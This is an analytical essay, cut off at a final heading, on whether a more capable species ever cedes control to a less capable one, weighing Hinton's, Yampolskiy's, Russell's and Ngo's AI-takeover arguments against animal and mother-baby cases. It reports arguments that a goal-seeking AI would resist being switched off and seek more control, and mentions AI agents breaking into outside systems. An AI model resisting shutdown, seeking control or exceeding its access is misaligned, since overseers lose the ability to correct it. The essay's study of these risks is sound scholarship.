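# Does a more capable species ever cede control to a less capable one? The argument from precedent and its counterexamples

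## What the claim says and who makes it

The argument from precedent, common in debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), is that more capable beings in nature and history do not submit to less capable ones, so humans should not expect to control machines that surpass them. Its best-known advocate is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the learning programs behind today's AI. In November 2026 Hinton hosted the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*, for Forbes Australia, that he told the audience there are "not many examples in nature" where something less clever is in charge of a cleverer system. He compared a human supervising such a system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", and thought the real gap might be far wider.

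### How the wording has changed

Hinton has made the point in public since at least 2015, when Raffi Khatchadourian met him at a Royal Society conference in London while reporting for The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Khatchadourian asked whether anyone could control an AI, and Hinton replied that this was like asking whether a child can control his parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", but that otherwise less intelligent things had "not a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones. At the time, Hinton expected no true AI before 2070.

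Dan Hendrycks later quoted Hinton's remark in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), under the heading "Intelligence Undermines Control", to support the view that people could do little to contain a selfish and highly intelligent AI. In May 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger, and within a week he had worded the claim in two different ways. He told CNN, in a report carried by KTVZ, that he knew of "very few examples". He told the Guardian "I don't know any examples", joking "at least, not since Biden got elected", in an interview that Technology Times reprinted.

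On BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme in December 2024, Hinton asked the guest editor, Sajid Javid, how many cases he knew of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one. Hinton answered "very few" himself, and offered only the mother and baby. He put a narrower version to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in a conversation excerpted in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*. There he asked for cases in which a "much smarter thing" answers to a "much less smart thing", and Kantrowitz said "Zero". Adding "much" excludes the mother and baby, because the two differ little in intelligence, as Hinton himself remarked in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. The words "in nature", in the 2026 version, also narrow the claim, by leaving out offices, armies and courts, where critics look for many of their counterexamples.

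Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further than Hinton. His paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) finds "no evidence to conclude" that a less intelligent agent can keep control of a more intelligent one indefinitely. It ends with a stronger claim, that people "can't permanently control" a superintelligence, meaning a system far beyond human ability at most tasks, because no design exists that would allow it. In a UofL News *Q&A* (2024), he said there was "no precedent of lower capability agents indefinitely staying in charge". On the podcast The Great Simplification (September 2026), he compared trying to build a safe superintelligence to trying to build a perpetual motion machine.

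### Never, rarely, cannot

People make three different claims about a more capable species ceding control to a less capable one: that it has never happened, that it rarely happens, and that it cannot happen. They switch between these claims, sometimes within a page, but a counterexample affects each one differently.

One sound counterexample is enough to refute "never". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made this point about the related claim that friendly AI is impossible, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes: "it only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier". Yampolskiy's own wording, though, includes "indefinitely". Taken literally, that word rules out every counterexample, since no arrangement has lasted forever. But then we learn very little from the claim, because history also lacks a case of the more capable party staying in charge forever. A fairer reading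 of "indefinitely" is "for as long as the two parties deal with each other", and a real case could refute that version of the claim.

The "rarely" version of the claim is consistent with a counterexample, and Hinton supplies one himself. A large number of exceptions would weaken it, as would a single exception that works by a mechanism engineers could copy. Hinton holds this version when he is being careful. In an interview that Fortune reported, he put the chance of AI taking control between 1% and 99%, and in the Nobel interview he called people who are sure of a takeover "crazy", along with people who are sure that all will be well.

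A single counterexample refutes the general "cannot" claim, because whatever has happened can happen. A defender can narrow the claim to superintelligence, as Yampolskiy does on The Great Simplification. He argues that all humans have about the same power and intelligence, so a group of them can restrain any one, and that a machine a million times smarter would end that equality. But if humans are too evenly matched for cases among them to count against the claim, those cases cannot support it either, and only comparisons between species remain.

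Yampolskiy supports "cannot" with theoretical arguments rather than past cases. *On Controllability of AI* argues that a mechanism able to restrain a superhuman agent must be at least as smart as that agent, so the mechanism needs a controller of its own, and so on without end. The paper also lists many reasons why nobody could fully predict or verify such a system. These arguments challenge a very high standard of control, under which the system never makes a mistake, however much it changes and whoever tampers with it. Ordinary control requires less, since a controller who can correct mistakes can survive some of them. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence might make a mistake nobody can undo.

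### The argument step by step

Hinton's one-sentence version leaves most of the argument unspoken. In full it needs something like this:

1. In almost every known case where two parties differed widely in capability, the less capable one did not control the more capable one.
2. Capability is the reason. A more capable party can foresee restraints and get round them.
3. People will build machines that are more capable than they are, across most tasks and by a wide margin.
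4. Those machines will pursue goals, and some of the goals will conflict with what people want.
5. Whatever holds the rare exceptions in place will be missing between people and these machines.
6. So people should not expect to keep control of them.

The record of past cases supports only the first premise. In support of the second, Hinton told CNN that an AI able to program will find its way round restrictions, and *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI, adds that a superintelligence might manipulate people into compliance. Critics deny the fourth when they call AI a tool with no will of its own. Hinton's reason for it, in the Toronto lectures, was that being intelligent and wanting what humans want are separate things. The fifth gets the least attention, though the argument depends heavily on it. Hinton says that evolution had to do a lot of work to give the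 baby its hold over the mother, which raises the question of whether engineers could do similar work on a machine.

The second premise matters more than its place in the list suggests, because without it the first is only a correlation. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), called the argument from human dominance over other animals "suggestive, but far from airtight", partly because one can dispute whether intelligence best explains human control. If numbers or a head start explain it better, a smarter newcomer would not necessarily take control. If the second premise is true, it would be a reason to worry even without a historical record.

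### What a missing precedent can prove

The strength of an argument from missing precedent depends on how many independent cases support it. AI Impacts, a research group, lists the comparison with gorillas beside similar ones about chimpanzees and Neanderthals. Gorillas do not control humans, and neither do tigers, wolves or whales, but these facts all follow from the rise of a single species, so they count as one case.

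Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of an exception depends heavily on how the precedents are counted. After *n* independent cases with no exception, the rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next case will be one. That is 1/102, or about 1%, if a hundred outmatched species count as a hundred cases, but 1/3 if the rise of humans counts as a single case. Neither figure is a forecast for AI, because the rule assumes that one knows nothing else about the matter.

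The strength of the precedent also depends on the comparison class. Exceptions look rare among species but, at least at first sight, common among people in organisations, since plenty of bosses have cleverer staff. AI might also belong to a separate class of agents designed by their would-be controllers. Carlsmith points out that humans will control many aspects of how they build and empower new agents. Gorillas had no say in the design of humans. The class of designed agents has hardly any past members, so precedent provides little evidence about it in either direction.

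In the Nobel Prize interview, Hinton accepted that "we've never been in that situation before" and concluded that people should do much more basic research on whether they can stay in control. The premises support this modest conclusion. A hundred failed attempts to stay in control would justify more pessimism, but there have been few attempts of any kind.

In physics, some things without precedent have proved possible, while others are impossible. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of drawing power from atoms as "moonshine". As The New Yorker retells it, Leo Szilard read the remark the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. About a decade later the bomb existed, so the lack of a precedent had not shown that atomic power was impossible. Perpetual motion also lacks a precedent, but physicists are right to be confident that it is impossible because it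 would violate the conservation of energy. Yampolskiy's comparison therefore needs a law of similar standing, which would have to come from his impossibility arguments rather than from past cases. He also puts the burden of proof on anyone who says the control problem is solvable. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to build when the stakes are this high, but it gives no estimate of how likely the problem is to be solvable.

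### Terms

Part of the dispute is about words. Hinton's BBC remarks drew two letters to the Guardian, published under the title *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot* (Withers and Burt, 2025). Rachel Withers accused him of "aspect blindness" and cited theorists who argue, in Freud's phrase, that man "is not master in his own house". That may be true, but many things influence what people do without controlling them. The terms below distinguish influence from control.

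| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How well an agent achieves goals across many kinds of task | A neighbour who can fix a roof, do the accounts and calm a quarrel |
| Narrow advantage | Being better at one task | A child who always beats her parents at a memory game |
| Control | Setting the goals of an arrangement and being able to correct or end it, even against the other party's wishes | A homeowner who tells a builder what to build and can send the builder off the site |
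| Influence | Changing what another does without setting its goals or being able to stop it | A friend whose praise of a restaurant gets you to try it |
| Delegation | Handing over a task while keeping the goal and the power to take the task back | Giving a flatmate your shopping list and your bank card |
| Ceding control | Giving up control, by choice or by drift, so that one can no longer take it back | A club that lets one member hold all the passwords until nobody else can get into its accounts |
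| Dependence | Needing another's help to reach one's goals, with or without loss of control | A patient who needs a surgeon but still decides whether to have the operation |
| Tool | A thing that acts only when someone uses it and pursues no goals on its own | A hammer |
| Agent | A being or system that chooses its own steps towards a goal over time | A travel agent who plans your trip and rebooks it after a strike |
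| Autonomy | How far a system acts without step-by-step direction | A taxi driver who picks the route has some; one who picks the destination has much more |

Hinton mostly speaks of intelligence. "Capability" is the more useful word here because it refers to what a species can achieve, whether through intelligence, speed or large numbers.

Control has two parts, choosing a system's goals and being able to stop it, and writers on AI often mention only one. *From Slaves to Synths?* asks whether humans could contain or deactivate a system, which covers stopping. Yampolskiy speaks of having the final say. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures, used both parts when he defined an AI takeover. In his account, which Wells (2026) transcribed in *Driverless*, AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who tried to stop them would have no more success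 than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. It also matters who has lost control. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) distinguishes local loss, where the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from general loss, where no human can.

The verb "cede" can mislead because it suggests that someone held control and willingly handed it over. Most of the cases that support the claim from precedent involve neither a surrender of control nor an escape from it. Humans, for example, were never under the control of gorillas. AI, by contrast, starts under human control, since people choose how to train it and run it on hardware they own. Closer precedents for AI are therefore cases in which the less capable party began with control and then kept or lost it. In those cases, the less capable party is the one that might cede control.

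### Four questions for every case

Four questions, put to each case in turn, separate control from the things that resemble it:

1. Who is more capable, and at what?
2. Who sets the goals?
3. Who can end the arrangement?
4. What holds it in place?

A homeowner hires a builder who is better at the narrow task of building but may or may not be the more capable person overall. The homeowner sets the goal. Either of them can walk away, and the homeowner can dismiss the builder against the builder's wishes. This arrangement depends on a contract, a court that would enforce it and a final payment that the homeowner has not yet made. Without the court and the payment, the homeowner would be relying on the builder's good nature.

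## Gorillas, chimpanzees and Neanderthals

The best evidence for the claim from precedent is the position of humans among other animals. Humans clear the forests where gorillas live, choose which to protect, and keep some gorillas in zoos. Gorillas have no comparable control over people, although an adult gorilla is far stronger than any person. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Richard Ngo have each based an argument about AI on this kind of comparison.

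### Three versions of the argument

Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, set out the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). As quoted in a Cato Institute review, he writes that around ten million years ago the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally created the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future" except what humans allow them. The problem is whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines of substantially greater intelligence. The argument is that humans' greater intelligence gave them control over the gorillas' future, and that people are now building machines more intelligent than themselves, so the human future may come to depend on what machines choose.

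Russell (2023) also raised the question without the gorilla comparison, asking in written testimony to the US Senate how people could keep power "forever" over entities that will become more powerful than they are (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he credits the question to Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, who said in a 1951 lecture that he expected machines to take control at some stage. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) uses the gorilla passage more cautiously, tying the danger to three conditions holding at once: a system at least as smart as the smartest human in every domain, a goal that almost everyone rejects, and resistance to correction or shutdown.

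In the TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom (2015) used a version of the argument from precedent to answer people who say they would simply switch a dangerous machine off. He pointed out that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, pound for pound, yet the fate of chimpanzees depends more on humans than on the chimpanzees themselves. He asked why the chimpanzees, or the Neanderthals, had not "flicked the off switch to humanity", since they had reasons to. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary, able to anticipate threats and plan around them. A superintelligent agent would be much better at this, he argued, so people should not be confident that they could switch one off.

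The conclusion is reasonable, but the chimpanzees are weak support for it. They never tried to stop the human lineage, and could not have understood why they might want to. People, by contrast, understand the danger and own the hardware. Russell gives a better illustration in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, where he compares switching off a superintelligence to beating AlphaGo, the champion Go-playing program, "just by putting stones on the right squares". This example is closer because AlphaGo's opponents were trying to win, though only on a Go board.

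The most careful of the three is Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*. Human intelligence, on Ngo's account, lets people coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and so control the world more than any other species does. If AIs become better at the tasks by which people keep that control, and do not want to obey, humans might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo calls this the "second species" argument and defends a version in which, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that:

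1. people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans;
2. those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals;
3. their goals will be misaligned, meaning that they aim at outcomes people do not want;
4. the development of such AIs will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo concludes by ranking the premises from most to least certain, assuming for each that the earlier premises hold. The order is first, fourth, third, second. None of the premises mentions an animal. Ngo uses human history as evidence that intelligence matters, but the premises need separate support with or without the gorilla comparison. Carlsmith's two-sentence version, by contrast, relies on the comparison alone: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans."

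### Why humans dominate

All these versions assume that humans dominate because they are more capable. This is almost true by definition, since a species that dominates nearly everywhere is capable. To learn anything about AI from it, we need to know where the capability comes from. Bigger brains are the obvious explanation, and psychologists have tested it.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old German children, who were too young for school. Ten tasks tested physical skills, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a stick to reach something. Six tested social skills, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze or working out what someone was trying to do. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the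 children should have led by a similar margin on both kinds of task.

| Group | Number tested | Average age | Physical tasks: correct answers | Social tasks: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 105 | 2.5 years | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 106 | 10 years | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | 32 | 6 years | about 59% | 33–36% |

The children scored about the same as the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, though the chimpanzees were better at adding quantities and using the stick. On the social tasks, the children scored about twice as high as either ape species. The researchers concluded that humans have a specialised ability to learn from others, which appears early and gives children access to what their group already knows.

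According to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), the researchers picked an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees, so the tie in the middle of the table is not evidence about adults. The informative result is that children who were no better with objects were already far better with people. Part of that gap may come from the setting, because a human ran every test and the children were dealing with their own species. Still, Tomasello and Moll (2010) report that a later analysis of the scores found no general factor, meaning no single ability that made an individual good at everything, and they reject the idea that humans just have "more cerebral horsepower".

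Other evidence also points to accumulated culture. According to Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a single human without tools or education would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) recounts the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on small, isolated populations that lost technologies their ancestors had, once too few people remained in contact to pass on the skills. Those people could do less than their ancestors, although they had the same kind of brain. By the dates in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026), *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and spent roughly the first 290,000 years without farming, so for nearly all of its existence the most intelligent species on Earth was in no position to decide what happened to gorillas.

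Bostrom accepts that technology is the immediate cause of human power, but he traces it back to fairly small changes in the brain over the 250,000 generations since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor. Without those changes there would have been no culture to accumulate. This is compatible with the children's scores if the changes mainly affected the ability to learn from one another. In that case, intelligence explains human power, but only through a very long process in which millions of people added to the culture they had inherited.

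To take control from humans, AI systems would need some way to gather and share knowledge, and they begin with part of that because companies train them on centuries of human writing. Ngo expects copying, cultural learning and self-improvement among many AIs to matter a good deal on the way to superintelligence, and Carlsmith points out that non-human agents could also form groups and invent technology. But humans facing AI would have institutions, machines and a head start, none of which gorillas had. Humans would also have their own AI, so some critics deny that they would be the less capable party.

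### Moths, calculators and idiot savants

The first objection listed in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk) is that elephants are much more intelligent than moths, yet it is hard to name any sense in which elephants have dominated moths. Carlsmith makes the same point with chimpanzees and mice. If power increased in proportion to intelligence, more intelligent animals should commonly dominate less intelligent ones.

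A defender of the argument can reply that elephants and moths have almost nothing to fight over, whereas the premise, as AI Impacts words it, is about conflicts over land use, in which humans tend to get their way. A defender can also reply that intelligence may bring power only above a threshold, once a species can build on what earlier generations learned. The evidence on culture fits this second reply.

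The idea of a threshold weakens the argument, though. Only one living species has crossed it, so comparisons between humans and other animals cannot show what happens when both parties are above it, as humans and AI would be.

AI Impacts also objects that "cognitive abilities" is too broad a term, since a calculator is better at sums than any human but doesn't dominate anyone. Ngo's wording deals with this because it refers to the tasks that let people keep control. The tasks Carlsmith lists are scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. A machine that was better than people at all of these would be very different from a calculator.

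John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, rejected the idea of a single scale of intelligence. He argued in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015) that a program which makes its owner intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. He concluded that no master algorithm for general intelligence can exist, and that adding neurons or transistors will not produce one. In his view, evolution built the human mind by bundling many "idiot savants", each good at one task, such as judging distances or reading faces.

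Russell replies to a similar argument by Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who holds that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees. Carlsmith compares intelligence to houses, which also differ in many ways, though a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. These replies succeed because a party can win a conflict without being better at everything. Tooby's own theory also allows for this, since if a large enough bundle of specialised programs made humans what they are, a larger bundle could produce something more capable.

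Tooby's other point, which is harder to dismiss, is that animals are intelligences with motives, and that people who fear AI project "primate dominance dramas" onto machines that want nothing. He was describing the AI of 2015, and thought it would be insane to give machines desires of their own. Ngo partly agrees, writing that human success took both intelligence and a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". Because humans had both, their history cannot show what intelligence does without the drive. Russell answers that a machine with almost any goal will have such a drive, because it will do worse at that goal if someone switches it off and so has a reason to prevent that.

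### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals come closest to being a second species above the threshold. They made tools, lived in groups and were the main human-like species in Europe and western Asia until modern humans spread across Eurasia around 45,000 years ago. They probably disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and the timing alone doesn't show that a cleverer species drove them out. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, sort the explanations into four groups, which can overlap.

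| Explanation | How it would have worked | Does it require modern humans to be more capable? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Small, isolated groups suffered from inbreeding, a shortage of mates and chance swings in births and deaths | No |
| Environmental | The climate and vegetation changed, or modern humans brought new diseases | No |
| Competition | Modern humans took the space and food, through better hunting, a broader diet, or superior cognition and social structure | Usually |
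| Admixture | Neanderthals interbred with modern humans until little of their separate ancestry remained | No |

Amadei and colleagues modelled interbreeding mathematically, with small numbers of modern humans repeatedly joining Neanderthal groups and neither species having any advantage in survival or reproduction. The Neanderthals number a few thousand, and the modern human population is ten to a hundred times larger. Almost all the Neanderthal genes disappear within 10,000 to 30,000 years. The model shows that superior intelligence was not necessary for this outcome, but it doesn't rule out that intelligence played a part. Someone who favours the competition view can still argue that modern humans were so much more numerous because they were better at getting food.

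Neanderthals were already in some difficulty before the main wave of modern humans arrived. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten newly sequenced samples of mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, with 49 earlier ones. It found that the population had contracted and that most later European Neanderthals descended from a group that began to diversify about 65,000 years ago in south-western France, which left them genetically very similar to one another. The climate was also shrinking their habitat. But *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* found that the habitat had been about as small around 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and Neanderthals had survived both times. This is evidence against climate as the whole explanation for their extinction, and it strengthens the case that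 modern humans contributed.

According to *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP*, nobody has substantiated direct confrontation between modern humans and Neanderthals, though the mere presence of modern humans may have kept Neanderthals out of the best habitats. *Contextualizing wild cereal harvesting at Middle Palaeolithic Ghar-e Boof* reports evidence against the common view that Neanderthals died out because of a limited diet. *Reconstructing Prehistoric Viral Genomes from Neanderthal Sequencing Data* suggests that infectious disease may have contributed to their extinction.

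Researchers agree that modern humans and Neanderthals met and had children together, and that Neanderthals were few. Many people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA. Modern humans who reached the Levant more than 100,000 years ago seem to have belonged to lineages that later died out, while Neanderthals survived for tens of thousands of years. If modern humans were the more capable species, that did not guarantee them success every time the two met.

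The Neanderthal case is poor evidence about control, because nothing suggests that either species ever set the other's goals or could have stopped it. It does support the worry that a population can disappear when it lives alongside a similar but more numerous one, even if nobody intends it.

### One case, many species

Counting the Neanderthals as a second case, with the rise of humans as the first, would lower the chance of an exception under Laplace's rule from 1/3 to 1/4. But the two cases are not independent, because gorillas and Neanderthals both faced modern humans. We also do not know that Neanderthals were less capable than modern humans.

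Counting pairs of non-human animals does not help either, because one species seldom controls another in nature. Parasites and ants that herd aphids are exceptions, but most species just eat, avoid or ignore one another. In a pair such as moths and elephants, neither species controls the other. A million such pairs would contain no counterexample to the claim from precedent, but only because they contain no examples of control. Counting them makes the claim look better supported than it is.

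A single case also makes it difficult to separate causes. Every species that lost ground to humans faced the same combination of large brains, language, accumulated technology, a varied diet, a growing population and a strong drive to expand. To tell how much intelligence contributed, we would want to see a species with large brains but without the drive to expand, or one with culture but a small population. In this case, the weaker side also did not design the stronger one, whereas people design AI.

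Humans' greater capability, together with whatever else they had, was enough to leave thousands of species dependent on human decisions. This single case shows that such an outcome is possible. Assigning a high probability to the same outcome with AI requires another argument, such as Ngo's premises about goals.

### Surviving and being in control

Some critics of the argument from precedent draw on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that species with different goals usually end up coexisting. Some species cooperate. Humans look after bees because bees pollinate crops, and gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. Others avoid each other, as swimmers avoid jellyfish because swimming away is easier than exterminating every jellyfish in the sea. Most are indifferent, as humans are to plankton. The critics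 say greater capability would make it easier for an AI to wipe people out, but would also make cooperation and avoidance easier, so there is no reason to expect extinction to become more likely. An AI could also bargain with people by talking to them, which humans have never been able to do with ants.

The argument usefully counters the idea that a powerful species automatically destroys weaker ones, but it is less reassuring about species that want what humans want. Unlike plankton, forest animals need land that people also use, and the critics acknowledge that these animals have suffered badly from people who had nothing against them. If AI systems came to need land and energy on a large scale, humans would be closer to the position of the forest animals. Greater capability can also remove the reason to cooperate. People kept millions of working horses until engines could do the work, and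 they might keep fewer bees if machines could pollinate crops more cheaply.

Even if the critics are right about survival, the claim from precedent is about control. Humans are more capable than bees overall, though bees are better at pollination. The beekeeper decides where the hive stands and how much honey to take. A colony can swarm and leave, but it cannot end beekeeping, whereas the beekeeper can destroy the colony. The arrangement lasts because the honey and the crops are valuable. Farmers depend on bees, sometimes heavily, without ceding any control to them. Jellyfish and plankton have even less influence over human plans. Some of the critics accept that an AI might keep people much as people keep domestic animals, and argue that people could flourish that way. Perhaps they could, but they would no longer set the goals or be able to end the arrangement.

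A species can also last a long time without dominating others. Klotz argues that success should be measured by persistence rather than dominance, and that intelligence has not proved its worth by that measure. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, a small body and a varied diet helped animals survive, but there is no sign that intelligence did. Mammals with larger brains now face a higher risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters. Humans have existed for only 300,000 years, which is too short a time to judge their persistence, and they may yet destroy themselves with their own inventions. These points bear on whether intelligence is good for a species in the long run, but none is an example of a long-lasting species, such as the horseshoe crab, controlling a more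 capable one.

Species that survive alongside humans differ greatly in how much their survival depends on human decisions. Mountain gorillas survive partly because people protect them, and people could stop. Bacteria, which make up more of the planet's living matter than all its animals together, would survive whatever people decided. Humans alongside a superintelligence could be in either position. They would be much safer in the bacteria's position, but they would not be in control in either.

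## Mothers and babies

Hinton grants one exception, the human baby, which cannot walk, talk or feed itself but can get an adult out of bed at night. Whether this counts as control has mattered more since 2025, when Hinton began proposing that AI be modelled on the relationship between mother and baby.

### How a baby moves its mother

A newborn influences adults mainly by crying. Its mother's hormones and brain begin to change before the birth, and researchers think these changes prepare her to respond, according to *Longitudinal Study of Maternal Beliefs About Infant Crying During the Postpartum Period*. *Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct* used magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, and found that the brains of people without children react differently to infant and adult cries within 100 to 200 milliseconds, probably before the listeners are aware of the sound.

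Bornstein, Putnick and colleagues (2017), in *Neurobiology of culturally common maternal responses to infant cry*, recorded 684 first-time mothers at home for an hour each, in 11 countries including Argentina, Kenya and South Korea, when their babies were five and a half months old. For every cry, they compared the mother's behaviour in the next five seconds with her behaviour at other times. A cry made mothers more likely to pick the baby up and talk to it, and less likely to start kissing, distracting, feeding or cleaning it. The pattern hardly varied between countries. It seems that a cry brings the mother over and she then has to work out what the baby needs.

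The same researchers scanned the brains of 43 American mothers while they listened to their own baby's cry and to noise of matching intensity and frequency. The cry produced more activity in regions that prepare movement and speech. Scans of 44 mothers in Shanghai, who heard recordings of other people's babies, gave similar results. A third experiment found a different pattern in women without children, but it had only 12 participants, including mothers, so it is weak evidence that motherhood causes the difference.

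Bornstein and colleagues call these reactions automatic. The word describes a readiness to act, but they note that crying sometimes provokes neglect or violence instead of care.

The evolutionary explanation is shared genes. A child inherits half of its genes from its mother, so if a gene makes mothers quicker to answer a cry, many of the babies who survive as a result will carry it, and the gene will spread. Affection matters to this process only through its effect on the baby's survival. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy opened a lecture on the subject with Darwin's remark that maternal love and maternal hatred are "all the same to the inexorable principle of natural selection".

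Shared genes explain why the response evolved, but a sound triggers it. Bornstein and colleagues describe experiments in which female deer approached a loudspeaker playing the distress calls of infant seals, cats, bats and humans, as if to help a fawn.

### Where their interests part

A mother and her baby share only half their genes, so natural selection favours slightly different behaviour in each. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers worked out the consequences in *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974). A mother is related to each of her children by 1/2, while a baby is related to itself by 1 and to a full brother or sister by 1/2. Selection therefore favours mothers who use their milk to save as many children as possible, and babies who act as if their own survival mattered twice as much as a sibling's.

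Suppose a few more months of breastfeeding would raise a baby's chance of reaching adulthood by 10 percentage points, a gain of 0.10 of a surviving child. Breastfeeding also delays the mother's next pregnancy and uses up her strength, so she loses some fraction of a future child. The net value to either party is the gain times that party's relatedness to the baby, minus the loss times that party's relatedness to the future child.

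| Cost in future siblings | Net value for the mother (½ × 0.10 − ½ × cost) | Net value for the baby (1 × 0.10 − ½ × cost) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.025 | +0.075 | Both do better if she continues |
| 0.15 | −0.025 | +0.025 | She does better to stop, the baby if she continues |
| 0.25 | −0.075 | −0.025 | Both do better if she stops |

Conflict arises whenever the cost is between one and two times the benefit. If the future siblings will have a different father, the baby is related to them by only 1/4, so conflict arises whenever the cost is between one and four times the benefit.

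Trivers also considered how a baby could get its way in such a conflict. Its mother is bigger and more experienced, and she has the milk, so he expected the young to rely on psychological tactics, such as crying as though they were hungrier than they are. According to Bornstein and colleagues, babies who cry during famines get better care. But selection also favours mothers who learn to discount exaggerated crying, and who use crying to judge how healthy the baby is and how much to invest in it.

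### Control or influence

A mother is more capable than her baby at nearly everything. The baby's only advantage is a cry that adults find hard to ignore.

A baby's cries can determine what its mother does in the next five minutes, and over several months they can wreck her sleep and her career plans, so people say that the baby runs the household. But the mother decides what is good for the baby, and her wish to keep it alive did not come from it. She will have it vaccinated, bath it and put it to bed even when it screams. She can also leave the room, hand the baby to its father or, in the worst cases, abandon it, while the baby cannot dismiss or replace her.

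The arrangement depends on the drives described above and on other people. Relatives notice a neglected child, and courts can remove it from its parents. Much of a baby's security therefore comes from adults who are as capable as its mother and can restrain her. Humans living with a superintelligence would have no such protectors unless other AI systems protected them.

By the definitions used here, this is unusually strong influence rather than control, because the baby neither sets its mother's goals nor has any power to stop her. It is also temporary, since the child becomes as capable as its mother in about twenty years and may later make decisions for her. Hinton's exception is therefore not a counterexample to the claim from precedent, even in its "never" form. It does show that a helpless party can do well for years without control if the capable party cares about it.

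### The proposal to build maternal instincts

Hinton drew a practical conclusion from the case at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Egan's CNN report, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, says Hinton considered it hopeless to keep AI submissive, because much smarter systems would find ways round any restraint. He expected any capable AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He therefore argued that people should build "maternal instincts" into AI, so that it still cares about them once it is more powerful than they are. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. He admitted that he did not know how to build in such instincts technically.

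He argued that the instinct would last. Most superintelligent mothers would not want to remove it, he said, "because they don't want us to die". The reasoning is sound, but it applies only to a system that already cares. A mother who could take a pill to stop loving her child would refuse it, because she would judge it by what she wants now. The word "most" is also worrying, since a single uncaring superintelligence might cause a disaster if the others could not restrain it.

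Hinton describes his model as a mother "being controlled by her baby", but his other remarks suggest that the AI would be in control. *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) quotes him as wanting AI to be more like a mother than an assistant, since people can dismiss an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". Being able to fire someone is a large part of controlling them. If the proposal worked, people would be safe and well looked after, but they would have ceded control to AI.

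He returned to the same conference in August 2026, shortly after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems. In *Godfather of AI*, Egan (2026) quotes him as saying that people must make AI "care about us more than they care about themselves", and that they might manage it "because we're still in control". This version makes it clearer that people have control now, while they still design the machines, and would depend on the machines' goodwill afterwards.

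### LeCun and Li

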